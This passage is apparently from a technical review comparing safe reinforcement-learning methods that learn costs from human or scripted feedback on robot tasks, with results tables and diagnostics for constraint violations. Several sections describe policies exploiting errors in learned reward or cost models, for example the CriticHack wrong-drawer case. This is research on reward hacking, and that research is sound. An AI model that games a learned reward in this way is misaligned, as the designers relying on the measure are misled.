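RLSF is given the threshold and has to learn only the cost. The table shows eight of its 11 tasks. Each entry lists the return first, followed by the share of unsafe steps for tasks with a limit of zero, or the average episode cost for the other tasks. The oracle is PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost.

| Task (limit) | Oracle, best seed | RLSF, average seed | RLSF's share of the oracle's return |
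|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle (0) | 45.3 / 0.4% | 36.4 / 1.9% | 80% |
| Car Circle (0) | 14.3 / 0.8% | 9.4 / 0.5% | 65% |
| HalfCheetah (0) | 2,787 / 0.4% | 2,113 / 0.06% | 76% |
| Walker2d (0) | 2,947 / 0.2% | 2,783 / 0.05% | 94% |
| Point Goal (40) | 26.2 / 34.2 | 24.7 / 35.1 | 94% |
| Car Goal (40) | 27.4 / 41.7 | 24.3 / 41.3 | 89% |
| Point Push (35) | 6.0 / 26.1 | 2.7 / 30.5 | 45% |
| Car Push (35) | 3.1 / 20.5 | 1.5 / 27.7 | 50% |

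Chirra and colleagues count RLSF as close to the oracle on seven of the 11 tasks, including HalfCheetah at 76 per cent. On Push, RLSF earned only about half as much as the oracle's best seed. Using the best seed explains only part of this gap. Li and colleagues' oracle averaged 4.8 over five seeds on Push with the same limit of 35, still well above RLSF's 2.7.

RLSF mostly kept to its limits. On Car Goal, it exceeded the limit by about one unsafe step per episode, and so did the oracle. It failed more clearly on Point Circle, where 1.9 per cent of steps were unsafe, or nearly ten in each 500-step episode.

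RLSF did much better than two methods that imitate accepted runs and avoid rejected ones. On Point Goal, one of these methods reached a return of 10.9 with a cost of 52.8, and the other a return of 1.6 with a cost of 30.6. Chirra and colleagues say they gave the two methods an advantage, because the script labelled every run the methods produced. But each label covered a whole run, while RLSF had a label for each of the 1,000 steps in a Goal run. RLSF therefore had far more information on Goal and Push, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead comes from the algorithm.

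The learned cost also worked for a different robot. Chirra and colleagues fitted a cost model to the Point robot's runs, leaving out the readings about the robot's own motion, and used it unchanged to train the four-legged Doggo. On Goal, Doggo reached a return of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 when it trained with the true cost. This is only weak evidence that constraints carry over between robots. Doggo's low return even with the true cost means that it barely performed the task, and a robot that hardly moves towards its goals doesn't test the constraint very hard.

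### When the agent has to infer the limit

PbCRL and TraCeS infer both the cost and the limit from the labels. Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with the plain Bradley-Terry model and RLSF, which again received the true limit. Each cell gives the average return, then the average true cost.

| Task (limit) | Oracle | PbCRL | Plain Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619 / 4.8 | 2,367 / 4.7 | 2,494 / 5.6 | 2,084 / 3.3 |
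| Walker2d (5) | 3,057 / 4.9 | 2,659 / 4.6 | 2,807 / 4.9 | 2,415 / 3.7 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 / 5.0 | 5,247 / 4.9 | 5,948 / 5.9 | 4,816 / 4.1 |
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

PbCRL's average cost was within the limit on all six tasks, while the plain model exceeded it on five. On the sixth, Walker2d, both stayed within the limit, and the dead zone and PbCRL's other additions only lowered the return.

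The differences are largest on Button. PbCRL nearly matched the oracle's return and cost, the plain model exceeded the cost limit of 40 by a quarter, and RLSF avoided almost all danger but earned less reward. With five seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average cost runs from about 41 to 61 for the plain model and from about 30 to 45 for PbCRL. It is therefore fairly certain that the plain model violates the limit, but PbCRL's true average could be above or below it.

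In another test, Li and colleagues set the cost limit to 20 on every task. The plain model exceeded it on all six. PbCRL exceeded it slightly on two, with a cost of 20.7 on Push and 20.3 on HalfCheetah.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and the MuJoCo simulator, and on four from Bullet Safety Gym, in which robots run down an avenue between two boundaries. The limit was 25 in all of them. RLSF's code doesn't support the four Bullet Safety Gym tasks.

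| Task | Oracle | TraCeS | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 43.2 / 16.2 | 41.9 / 1.6 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 41.1 / 19.8 | 39.9 / 2.6 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 14.3 / 33.8 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 13.7 / 20.2 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 2,221 / 5.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,373 / 22.4 | 2,469 / 0.5 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,611 / 17.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 |
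| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 | 2,798 / 0.3 |
| AntRun | 684 / 25.4 | 591 / 21.4 | – |
| BallRun | 580 / 17.8 | 457 / 24.7 | – |
| CarRun | 578 / 22.0 | 568 / 23.3 | – |
| DroneRun | 459 / 33.2 | 440 / 13.6 | – |

TraCeS kept its average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks. The PPO-Lagrangian oracle, which has access to both the cost and the limit, exceeded it on five: PointCircle2, CarCircle2, Hopper, AntRun and DroneRun. Only the excess on DroneRun is unlikely to be due to chance.

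#### How a learned limit can be safer than the true one

TraCeS also trains its policy with PPO-Lagrangian, so the algorithm doesn't explain the difference, but the two agents have different targets. The oracle is trained to bring its average cost to 25, and because the cost oscillates during training, it can easily finish a little above. TraCeS is trained to keep 90 per cent of episodes below 25, which usually requires a lower average. If episode costs followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, the average would have to be about 18.6, which leaves room for it to oscillate without exceeding 25. The inequality that TraCeS uses to turn probabilities into costs makes the target even stricter.

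Across the 12 tasks, the average cost was 18.8 for TraCeS and 21.4 for the oracle, which fits this explanation. Another oracle used PID control to reduce the oscillation and exceeded the limit on only one task, which also fits. A designer could probably make PPO-Lagrangian just as safe by setting its limit to 19 instead of 25.

Caution doesn't explain every result, however. On Walker2d, TraCeS averaged 24.1 with a standard deviation of 3.9 across eight seeds, so at least one seed must have exceeded 25. RLSF had a higher return and almost no safety cost on this task, but it was given the limit and used 15,227 labelled runs, compared with 5,735 for TraCeS.

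### Why RLSF's results differ between studies

RLSF nearly matched the oracle on Goal in its own study but earned a quarter of the oracle's return in the PbCRL study. On Circle with the Car robot, it was safe in its own study but exceeded the safety limit in the TraCeS study. In both comparisons, the two studies used different labels.

| Task and study | Labels given to RLSF | Limit | Share of the oracle's return | True cost |
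|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, Chirra and colleagues | Every step | 40 | 94% | 35.1 |
| Goal, Li and colleagues | Whole runs | 20 | 25% | 8.2 |
| Car Circle, Chirra and colleagues | Whole runs | 0 | 65% | 2.7 |
| CarCircle1, Low and colleagues | Total cost so far, every 20 steps | 25 | 78% | 33.8 |

#### Too cautious on Goal

RLSF's return on Goal fell by 77 per cent between the two studies, and the stricter limit accounts for little of that drop. The oracle's return was only 10 per cent lower under the stricter limit, at 23.5 with a limit of 20 compared with 26.2 with a limit of 40.

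The labels are probably the main cause. Li and colleagues gave every method 20,000 queries. At one query per step, that would cover only 20 Goal runs, whereas Chirra and colleagues used 7.9 million step labels. When labels apply to whole runs, many harmless steps get a cost of 1.

The cost model greatly overestimated how often the robots acted unsafely. At the end of training, the Goal robot took 8.2 unsafe steps per episode, but the cost model counted 89.5, so it must have marked at least 81 harmless steps as unsafe. Because 89.5 is far above the limit of 20, the weight on cost was still rising, which increased the penalty for entering places that were safe. The same happened on Button, where the true cost was 4.3 and the learned cost was 78.0.

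Chirra and colleagues had already found that longer segments made RLSF perform much worse on Goal, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The PbCRL study shows that PbCRL makes better use of 20,000 labels on obstacle tasks, but not that RLSF would be overcautious if it had a label for every step.

#### Too loose on CarCircle1

RLSF's average cost of 33.8 on CarCircle1 does not contradict the proof that its learned cost is never too low, because the test did not meet the proof's conditions. The proof requires an "unsafe" label for every segment that contains an unsafe step, but Low and colleagues gave RLSF the same kind of labels as TraCeS, which record whether the total cost so far is still below 25.

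Under this rule, a car can spend 20 steps outside the boundary, return, and still be labelled "safe" at every checkpoint, so all 20 unsafe steps enter the training data as safe. If this happens often enough, the cost model assigns no cost to leaving the boundary. The opposite error occurs once a run's total reaches 25, because every later step counts as unsafe even if the car is driving safely. Together, these errors could explain why RLSF was too loose on CarCircle1 but too cautious on PointCircle1, where its cost was 1.6, although nobody has tested this.

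Results also varied widely between training runs. The standard deviation over eight seeds was 41.7, so at least one seed must have averaged 78 or more unsafe steps. With this much uncertainty, RLSF's true average could still be below 25, but a method that sometimes produces a policy this unsafe is unreliable with these labels.

On HalfCheetah, where the only constraint is a speed limit, the three studies agree much more closely. RLSF earned 76, 80 and 82 per cent of the oracle's return, with low costs in all three. A cost model can easily identify speed as the cause of an unsafe run, which is probably why the differences in labelling mattered less.

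### Learning from recordings

PreSA learns only from recorded segments. Gong and colleagues compared it with three other methods that used only feedback:

- Binary Alignment gives a positive label only to segments that are both safe and preferred, and trains on that one label.
- Safe-segment imitation copies the segments labelled safe.
- Safe RLHF with CDT fits reward and cost models, then trains a Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which predicts actions from the reward and cost that remain.

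They also tested imitation of whole safe runs, using the true cost to identify which runs were safe. The table gives the normalised reward and cost for each collection, averaged over its individual tasks. A cost above 1 is a violation. MetaDrive is a driving simulator.

| Method | Safety Gym (10 tasks) | Bullet Safety Gym (4) | MetaDrive (3) | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSA | 0.22 / 0.89 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.27 / 0.44 | 3 of 17 |
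| Binary Alignment | 0.10 / 0.82 | 0.06 / 1.70 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 5 of 17 |
| Safe-segment imitation | 0.28 / 1.20 | 0.39 / 2.42 | 0.09 / 0.16 | 10 of 17 |
| Safe RLHF with CDT | 0.24 / 1.50 | 0.53 / 1.71 | 0.39 / 1.28 | 12 of 17 |
| Imitation of whole safe runs | 0.27 / 0.63 | 0.41 / 0.86 | 0.20 / 1.20 | 4 of 17 |

Across all 17 tasks, PreSA had the lowest average cost (0.67) and the fewest violations. It failed on both Button tasks with the Car robot (1.87 and 1.27) and on the speed limit for the Swimmer robot (1.96).

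PreSA did not always have the lowest cost among the feedback methods. Gong and colleagues report an average cost of 0.78 for PreSA in Safety Gym, which would be the lowest, but their results for the ten individual tasks average 0.89, higher than Binary Alignment's 0.82. On MetaDrive, Binary Alignment and safe-segment imitation also had lower costs than PreSA. They earned very little reward in these cases, though, so PreSA still offered the better combination of reward and cost.

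In Safety Gym, imitating whole safe runs gave a higher reward and a lower cost than PreSA. Gong and colleagues describe this method as having access to the true cost, but it needs only a safe or unsafe label for each recorded run, which a person could supply. Imitating only the safe segments gave about the same reward but nearly twice the cost. So if someone can label whole runs, imitating the safe ones is a sensible first choice for tasks like these. PreSA was safer in Bullet Safety Gym, where it got a lower reward, and on MetaDrive, where imitation failed badly on one of the three tasks.

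The results are weaker evidence for the claim that errors in learned rewards and costs add up and make policies unsafe. Safe RLHF with CDT violated the limit on 12 tasks, but CDT with the true rewards and costs violated it on 10, so most of these failures would probably have occurred even with a perfect cost model.

### When lower return is the price of safety

Gong and colleagues varied PreSA's strictness setting $\delta$ on two Bullet Safety Gym tasks, DroneCircle and BallRun. The table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost.

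| Strictness $\delta$ | DroneCircle | BallRun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 / 2.21 | 0.35 / 1.94 |
| 0.65 | 0.59 / 1.83 | 0.22 / 0.43 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 / 1.43 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.54 / 1.13 | 0.20 / 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.54 / 0.72 | 0.19 / 0.09 |

On DroneCircle, the strictest setting cut the cost by two thirds and the reward by only a tenth. The last increase in strictness brought the policy within the limit without reducing the reward. On BallRun, the first increase made the policy safe but reduced the reward by more than a third. Further increases lowered a cost that was already well within the limit and reduced the reward slightly more.

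No single setting is best for both tasks. A setting of 0.65 is enough for BallRun, but it leaves DroneCircle's cost at almost twice the limit. To be careful, a designer who can't measure the true cost would have to choose 0.95 and accept the unnecessary loss on BallRun.

#### The price with a perfect cost function

An oracle agent shows how much a limit reduces return when the cost function is correct. Li and colleagues trained their oracle agent on five of their tasks under two limits.

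| Task | Return under the looser limit | Return under the stricter limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 9.0 (limit 40) | 2.6 (limit 20) | −71% |
| Push | 4.8 (limit 35) | 1.8 (limit 20) | −62% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,803 (limit 20) | 2,619 (limit 5) | −7% |
| Humanoid | 6,248 (limit 20) | 5,876 (limit 5) | −6% |
| Walker2d | 3,075 (limit 20) | 3,057 (limit 5) | −1% |

On Button and Push, the robot has to pass close to obstacles to do its task, so a strict limit removes most of the return. In the speed tasks, it can run just below the speed limit and lose little return.

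PbCRL's return can be low because the safety limit is strict or because its learned cost model is inaccurate. On Push with a cost limit of 20, PbCRL and the oracle both earned 1.8, so the low return was due to the limit. With a limit of 35, PbCRL earned a third less than the oracle at nearly the same true cost (34.9 against 36.2). The lower return came with almost no gain in safety, and errors in the cost model are the most likely reason for it. The same is true of the speed tasks, where PbCRL earned 10 to 13 per cent less than the oracle at almost equal cost.

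On Button, RLSF kept its cost to 4.3, far below both the oracle's cost and the limit of 40, but it earned very little reward. Its cost model counted harmless steps as unsafe, so the robot gave up its task to be much safer than the limit required. An oracle with a limit of 4 might also have earned very little.

#### Lower return and higher cost

On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, TraCeS had both a lower return and a higher true cost than the oracle, so greater safety can't explain its lower return. The pattern was the same on Ant, although the difference in cost there could be due to chance.

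Another experiment by Low and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They raised the limit from 25 to 50 on four tasks, which should let an agent earn at least as much reward as before.

| Task | Oracle's return: limit 25 / limit 50 | TraCeS's return: limit 25 / limit 50 | TraCeS's cost: limit 25 / limit 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,313 / 3,239 | 2,885 / 2,524 | 19.5 / 38.9 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 1,385 | 1,611 / 1,373 | 17.1 / 47.9 |
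| AntRun | 684 / 696 | 591 / 512 | 21.4 / 43.9 |
| CarRun | 578 / 599 | 568 / 641 | 23.3 / 49.9 |

TraCeS stayed within the new, looser limit, but on three of the four tasks it took about twice as many unsafe steps or more than under the stricter limit, and still got a lower return. The comparison is imperfect because the number of labelled runs also differed between the two experiments. But on Ant and Hopper, TraCeS had more labels under the looser limit, which should have helped it, so the limit evidently wasn't what held back its return on those two tasks.

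The quality of the cost model is a likelier cause, because TraCeS achieved a higher return when it had more labels. On Walker2d, its return rose from 1,657 with 1,000 labelled runs to 2,211 with about 5,700, while its cost rose from 22.6 to 24.1. Low and colleagues found that TraCeS stayed within the limit on all 12 tasks even with 1,000 labelled runs, so the shortage of labels reduced its return but not its safety. Designers without an oracle can make the same comparison. If extra labels raise the return and raters reject no more of the new policy's runs than before, the earlier shortfall in return came from the cost model.

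## Finding the cause of a violation

When a trained agent exceeds its limit, the designer has to decide whether to collect better labels or change the training. If the agent also exceeds the limit according to its cost model, training has failed to enforce the learned constraint. If the cost model puts the agent within the limit, the model is wrong about that agent's runs. Both failures can occur in the same agent.

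### Splitting the excess

Let $C$ be the agent's average true cost and $d$ the limit. Let $\hat C$ be the average learned cost of the same runs, converted to the scale of the true cost so that the learned threshold equals $d$. Then

$$C-d=(\hat C-d)+(C-\hat C).$$

The first term is the policy's learned cost minus the limit, and the second is its true cost minus its learned cost, both measured on the policy's own runs. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 40 and the learned cost is 28, the excess of 15 splits into 3 and 12. Most of the excess comes from the cost model's error, so the designer should start with the cost model.

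The conversion is trivial for RLSF because its learned cost counts unsafe steps. A Bradley-Terry cost has an arbitrary unit, so the designer needs some runs with both costs to work out how many unsafe steps one unit represents. If the learned cost is at or below its threshold, no conversion is necessary, because the whole violation is then due to the cost model.

The table applies this to the plain Bradley-Terry agents of Li and colleagues, who used simulated feedback. The learned threshold is 0, and the last column gives means and standard deviations over five seeds.

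| Task (limit) | Agent's true excess | Oracle's true excess | Difference | Agent's learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 6.97 | 0.70 | 6.27 | 0.12 ± 1.36 |
| Push (35) | 6.85 | 1.17 | 5.68 | 1.62 ± 0.46 |
| Button (40) | 10.78 | −1.75 | 12.53 | −0.51 ± 0.95 |

On Goal, the agent's true cost was 26.97. One unit of learned cost would have to equal 29 unsafe steps for the 0.12 to explain even half of the excess. A run with no unsafe steps would then have a learned cost of about −0.7 and a predicted chance of being safe of only 67 per cent, which is implausible for a model fitted to error-free labels.

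The oracle leads to the same conclusion. It used the same training algorithm with the true cost and reached 20.70. Training therefore seems to account for 0.70 of the excess and the cost model for the other 6.27, or 90 per cent. With five seeds per agent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 6.27 runs from about 3 to 10.

This inference assumes that the algorithm would miss a learned limit by about as much as it misses the true one. The assumption can fail because a learned cost may be noisier than the true cost and changes whenever someone refits the model. It probably fails on Push, where the oracle comparison also suggests that the cost model caused the violation, but the agent's learned cost was clearly above its threshold. If one unit equals about four unsafe steps, the policy's failure to meet its learned constraint explains the entire violation. On Button, the average learned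 cost was below the threshold and the oracle stayed within the limit, so both methods suggest that the cost model was the cause.

Training can also go wrong when the network that predicts the future cost from each state makes estimates that are too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies these underestimates as a key cause of violations. They can occur even when the agent receives the true cost at every step. In the split above, they contribute to the first term, because $\hat C$ adds up the costs of completed runs and doesn't use the network's predictions.

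### Four tests

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Have raters label new runs of the final policy | They reject runs that the cost model rates as safe | Cost model |
| | They reject runs that the cost model also rates as unsafe | Training |
| Retrain with the true cost, if there is one | The new agent keeps to the limit | Cost model |
| | The new agent exceeds it too | Training, at least in part |
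| Compare the predicted and observed shares of unsafe runs | Raters reject more runs than predicted | Cost model |
| | The shares match, but the average true cost is too high | Cost model underestimates the worst runs, or training fell short |
| Check when the predicted cost peaks | It peaks far from the fault | Cost model assigns cost to the wrong steps |

The first test needs new labels for runs of the final policy. If the model predicts that 5 per cent of runs are unsafe and raters reject 20 out of 100, the true share is probably between 13 and 29 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. High accuracy on older runs can't replace these labels. The TraCeS model of Low and colleagues classified 89 to 97 per cent of held-out runs correctly before policy training began, but they warn that this figure isn't the main indicator of safety.

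For the second test, the retrained agent must use the same algorithm as the original. On AntRun, Low and colleagues gave five constrained algorithms the true cost and a limit of 25. Average costs ranged from 13.8 for a version of Saute RL to 55.2 for CUP, although CUP's results varied widely between seeds. A researcher who compares the agent with an oracle trained by a different algorithm could therefore blame the cost model for the algorithm's failure, or the reverse.

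Low and colleagues applied the third and fourth tests to four tasks with simulated feedback. In their plots, the predicted probability that a run was acceptable stayed high when the true cost was below 25 and fell quickly when it was higher. The predictions varied most near the limit, where a high-return policy is likely to operate.

The timing test located the step at which each run's total true cost passed the limit. It then divided the average predicted cost in a five-step window near that step by the average over the whole run. If the window averages 0.08 per step and the run averages 0.01, the ratio is 8. These ratios were mostly well above 1. A second ratio compared the predicted cost of harmless steps with the run's average. On Walker2d it was well below 1, so the model hadn't simply spread the cost over the whole run.

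Someone without a true cost could ask raters to mark when the fault happened. A peak slightly before that moment is not a concern, since it may be a useful early warning. The test doesn't measure the size of the peaks, so a model that puts them in the right places can still underestimate every one by half.

### How training finds the cost model's errors

A cost model can be accurate on average but still underestimate the cost of the runs its agent chooses. Suppose 100 routes earn the same reward and each has a true cost of 30. The model's errors are independent between routes, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4. The lowest predicted cost will be about 20. An agent trained to find a low-cost route will choose that one and appear to meet a limit of 20, although the route's true cost is 30. The gap between predicted and true cost grows with the number of routes available.

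Raising the weight on cost doesn't help if the cost model has missed a danger completely. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions. The reward and cost are both 0 for the safe action and both 1 for the unsafe one. The cost limit is 0, but the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions because its data contained no unsafe event. Even if the weight rises without end in response to the true cost, it multiplies a predicted cost of 0, so the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action. To prevent this, the model has to recognise costs in the states the policy visits.

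*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general result about learned models of an environment. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower in the real environment. Exploitability is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, and the same theory covers errors in a reward function. The result doesn't show how much harm a particular error will cause, so that has to be measured in experiments.

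#### Experiments with learned rewards

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied robots that plan by simulating 256 variations of a short sequence of actions. A learned reward model scores each variation, and a temperature setting controls how heavily the planner weights high scores. When a robot arm had to open a drawer, a policy copied from demonstrations and a planner using the true reward each succeeded in all ten runs. With a reward model fitted to 300 comparisons by one of the researchers, the planner failed in all 20 runs at the setting that weighted high scores most heavily. Its true return was 76 per cent below the copied policy's, although the reward model predicted 97 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly.

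The researcher could not rank the runs in 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose instead ranked the runs in all 300 pairs by true return, the planner opened the drawer in six out of ten runs. When they used only the other 245 pairs, also ranked by true return, it never did. Opening the drawer apparently depended on the rankings of the 55 pairs whose runs the researcher had found too similar to compare.

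A reward model fitted to 500 simulated comparisons was 88 per cent accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's own candidates correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns. The arm moved to a part of the workspace that the data didn't cover, where the model's scores were too high. When half of the 500 labels came from the planner's own runs, the return under the strongest search rose from 504 to 834.

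The control with the true reward also shows when the reward model isn't the cause. On Hopper, stronger search lowered the true return from 468 to 356 with the learned reward and from 575 to 396 with the true reward. Better labels therefore probably wouldn't have prevented the drop with the learned reward.

A rising success rate can hide this kind of error. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened another drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they trained on the simulator's record of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, a change that could be due to chance.

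Robometer gave the initial policy's successful runs an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-drawer runs 0.61. The average over all runs was 0.32, because most failures achieved very little. Luo and colleagues show that gentle training makes a type of run more common if its average score exceeds that of the runs it can replace. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. A check based on this rule made correct predictions in all nine of their studies, seven of them before training.

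The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of 120 trials, policies trained with Robometer in 24.2 per cent, and policies trained on the completion record in 10.0 per cent.

#### What this means for learned costs

The designer should be able to run a similar check on a learned cost by scoring each run as reward minus $\lambda$ times learned cost. Suppose runs that clip a hazard have an average reward of 20 and an average learned cost of 2, while the averages across all runs are 12 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 3, the scores are 14 and 9, so training should make clipping more common. The prediction would hold only for small changes to the policy, and the designer would have to repeat the check as $\lambda$ changes.

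Neither experiment used Safety Gym tasks or a learned cost, and no published study appears to have measured this effect in that setting. The plain Bradley-Terry agents' violations don't prove it, because a model that underestimates every policy's cost would also produce them. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare the cost model's error on runs from early in training with its error on the final policy's runs. If the error grows, the policy has moved to where the model is wrong. Li and colleagues achieved a lower cost on Goal by refreshing the model, which fits this explanation, but the refreshed model also had more labels.

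### Using the cost model on another robot

A cost model may have learned to recognise hazards, or only how one robot moves near them. Training a different robot with the same model can help show which. In the transfer test mentioned earlier, Chirra and colleagues trained Doggo with the Point robot's cost models, which did not use the robot's speed and acceleration. They tested Circle as well as Goal, with simulated feedback. The table shows averages over three seeds.

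| Doggo's task (limit) | Trained with the true cost | Trained with Point's cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Circle (0) | Return 2.69, 0.63% of steps unsafe | Return 2.00, 0.18% of steps unsafe |
| Goal (40) | Return 1.45, cost 40.9 | Return 1.20, cost 37.3 |

On Circle, the transferred cost model reduced Doggo's unsafe steps, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The return was a quarter lower, though with three seeds that difference is less certain. The Circle model was trained on labels for whole runs, which tend to make the learned cost too high, so some of that overestimate may have carried over to Doggo.

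On Goal, the two costs are too close to tell apart with three seeds. Doggo barely performed the task even with the true cost.

A failed transfer would be easier to interpret. If Doggo had kept to the limit with the true cost but not with the transferred one, the model would probably have relied on something specific to the Point robot. Leaving speed and acceleration out of the model's inputs reduces that risk, but the model then can't represent a rule against driving too fast near an obstacle. A successful transfer also can't reveal a danger missing from the labels, because the model would omit it for both robots.

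### Keeping the limit by abandoning the task

An agent can also stay within its limit because it has largely stopped doing its task. Its cost is then far below the limit, and its return is close to zero or negative.

The RLSF agents in Li and colleagues' comparison show how the split identifies the cause of a violation. Both costs count unsafe steps, so they can be compared without conversion.

| Task (limit) | Return | True cost minus limit | Learned cost minus limit | True cost minus learned cost |
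|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 5.78 | −11.80 | 69.52 | −81.32 |
| Push (35) | 1.07 | −14.95 | 45.48 | −60.43 |
| Button (40) | −2.01 | −35.74 | 38.04 | −73.78 |

On all three tasks, the agent was well within the true limit but far over the learned one. The cost model counts so much harmless floor as unsafe that there may be no policy that both performs the task and meets the learned limit, so exceeding that limit doesn't mean that the training algorithm is at fault.

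The model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem. It classified 83 per cent of Goal runs correctly, even though its estimate of the final policy's average cost was 11 times the true value. Li and colleagues classified each run by combining the model's safety probabilities for all the steps in the run, whereas training counted the steps with a probability below one half. A diagnostic test should use the same quantity as training.

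A low return can also come from the cost limit or the algorithm. CPO, for example, lost reward under a limit of zero even though it had the true cost. On Button, the oracle earned 9.0 with the same limit and algorithm as RLSF, so neither explains RLSF's return of −2.0.

Without an oracle, a designer can show raters the runs that the cost model rejects. If the raters accept most of these runs, the model is too strict, and the designer should correct it before loosening the limit. Some of the runs should come from earlier in training, when the robot was still attempting the task, because a robot that barely moves gives raters little to judge.

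## Trials with real people

Even studies that involve people rely mostly on scripts. Gong and colleagues tested PreSA on 38 tasks with scripted labels and on two with labels from people. Low and colleagues used a script for 12 tasks and a person for one.

A script checks every step against the same limit, but a person can miss a brief contact with the edge of a hazard. Two attentive raters can also disagree. If one accepts up to 15 unsafe steps and the other up to 35, the first will label a run with 25 unsafe and the second will label it safe, and a model fitted to both sets of labels will match neither rater's limit. Low and colleagues warn that standards may also shift, for example as operators become stricter. The virtual-reality experiment with prompted feedback suggested that the way people are asked for feedback matters too. Disagreement and shifting standards mostly affect runs near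 the limit, where high-return agents tend to operate.

### Driving judged by people

Gong and colleagues ran their human study in a driving simulator, where a car had to cross an intersection or make a U-turn as fast as possible without a collision. To get varied recordings, they trained policies with different cost functions and saved them at several stages of training. People then watched pairs of recorded segments and judged which segment did the task better, whether each was safe, and which was better overall. They answered one type of question at a time, in a new random order, so that their answers would influence each other less.

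PreSA learned from the first two types of answer. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which also trains a policy directly from comparisons, used only the overall preferences. The third method was the Safe RLHF variant with separate reward and cost models. People then judged new runs of the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each run.

| Method | Intersection: judged safe | U-turn: judged safe | Both tasks | 95% interval for both |
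|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSA | 87% | 83% | 85% | 74–92% |
| CPL with overall preferences | 80% | 73% | 77% | 65–86% |
| Safe RLHF with CDT | 70% | 55% | 63% | 50–74% |

The intervals assume 60 independent runs per method, with ten for each of three seeds on each task. (The 55 per cent doesn't correspond to a whole number of runs out of 30, so that count may have differed slightly.)

PreSA's lead over Safe RLHF is about 22 percentage points (interval 7 to 38). Its lead over CPL is 8 points (interval −6 to 22), which could be due to chance. Gong and colleagues conclude from the CPL comparison that separate safety labels help people teach safe driving. That is plausible, but a study would need about 350 runs per method for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this small.

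Even the larger difference is less certain than its interval suggests, because each method's 60 runs came from only six trained policies. If the verdicts on runs of the same policy had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to between −3 and 48 points. The paper gives no results for individual seeds, so readers can't estimate the correlation. It also doesn't give the number of raters or how often they agreed.

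Raters scored PreSA higher on task performance than CPL and Safe RLHF, so its safety didn't come from neglecting the task. With PreSA's score set to 1, CPL scored 0.91 and Safe RLHF 0.87. Raters still judged about one in seven of PreSA's runs unsafe.

### Keeping a robot upright

Low and colleagues used human labels to teach the HalfCheetah robot to keep its balance. An annotator marked a run as a violation if the robot fell forward or backward within 150 steps. Each method used three seeds, with 100 labelled runs per seed. The annotator then judged ten new runs per seed without knowing which method had produced them.

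The paper gives only averages and standard deviations, but with ten runs per seed, just one set of results fits each pair of figures.

| Method | Average share of runs without a fall | Individual seeds |
|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 66.7% | 50%, 60%, 90% |
| RLSF | 50.0% | 40%, 50%, 60% |
| Cost and threshold learned separately | 33.3% | 10%, 20%, 70% |

TraCeS had the best average, but the study is too small to rank the methods. Its lead over RLSF was five runs out of 30, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference is −8 to 41 points even if all runs are independent. The weakest method's best seed did better than two of the three TraCeS seeds.

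The researchers switched off the task reward to isolate the effect of the labels. HalfCheetah normally earns reward by running fast, which can make it harder to stay upright, but in this trial a robot that stood still for 150 steps would have had a perfect score. The study therefore can't show how much task reward the robot would lose by respecting the constraint, or whether it would still respect the constraint if breaking it earned more reward. A fall is also easy to recognise, so the people labelling probably disagreed much less than they would have about risky driving.

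### Simulated mistakes

Researchers usually imitate human error by flipping some of a script's labels at random, as in the TraCeS test described earlier. Low and colleagues argue that this noise makes the method more cautious, because less consistent predictions make its constraint stricter. That fits AntRun with up to 10 per cent of labels wrong, where both return and cost fell. It doesn't fit the results at 20 per cent, because more caution should have lowered the cost. AntRun's average cost was slightly higher than without noise, even though its return was 37 per cent lower. On Hopper, the cost more than doubled while the return fell by 8 per cent.

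Gong and colleagues flipped PreSA's safety labels and its task preferences in separate tests. The table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost, where a cost above 1 is a violation.

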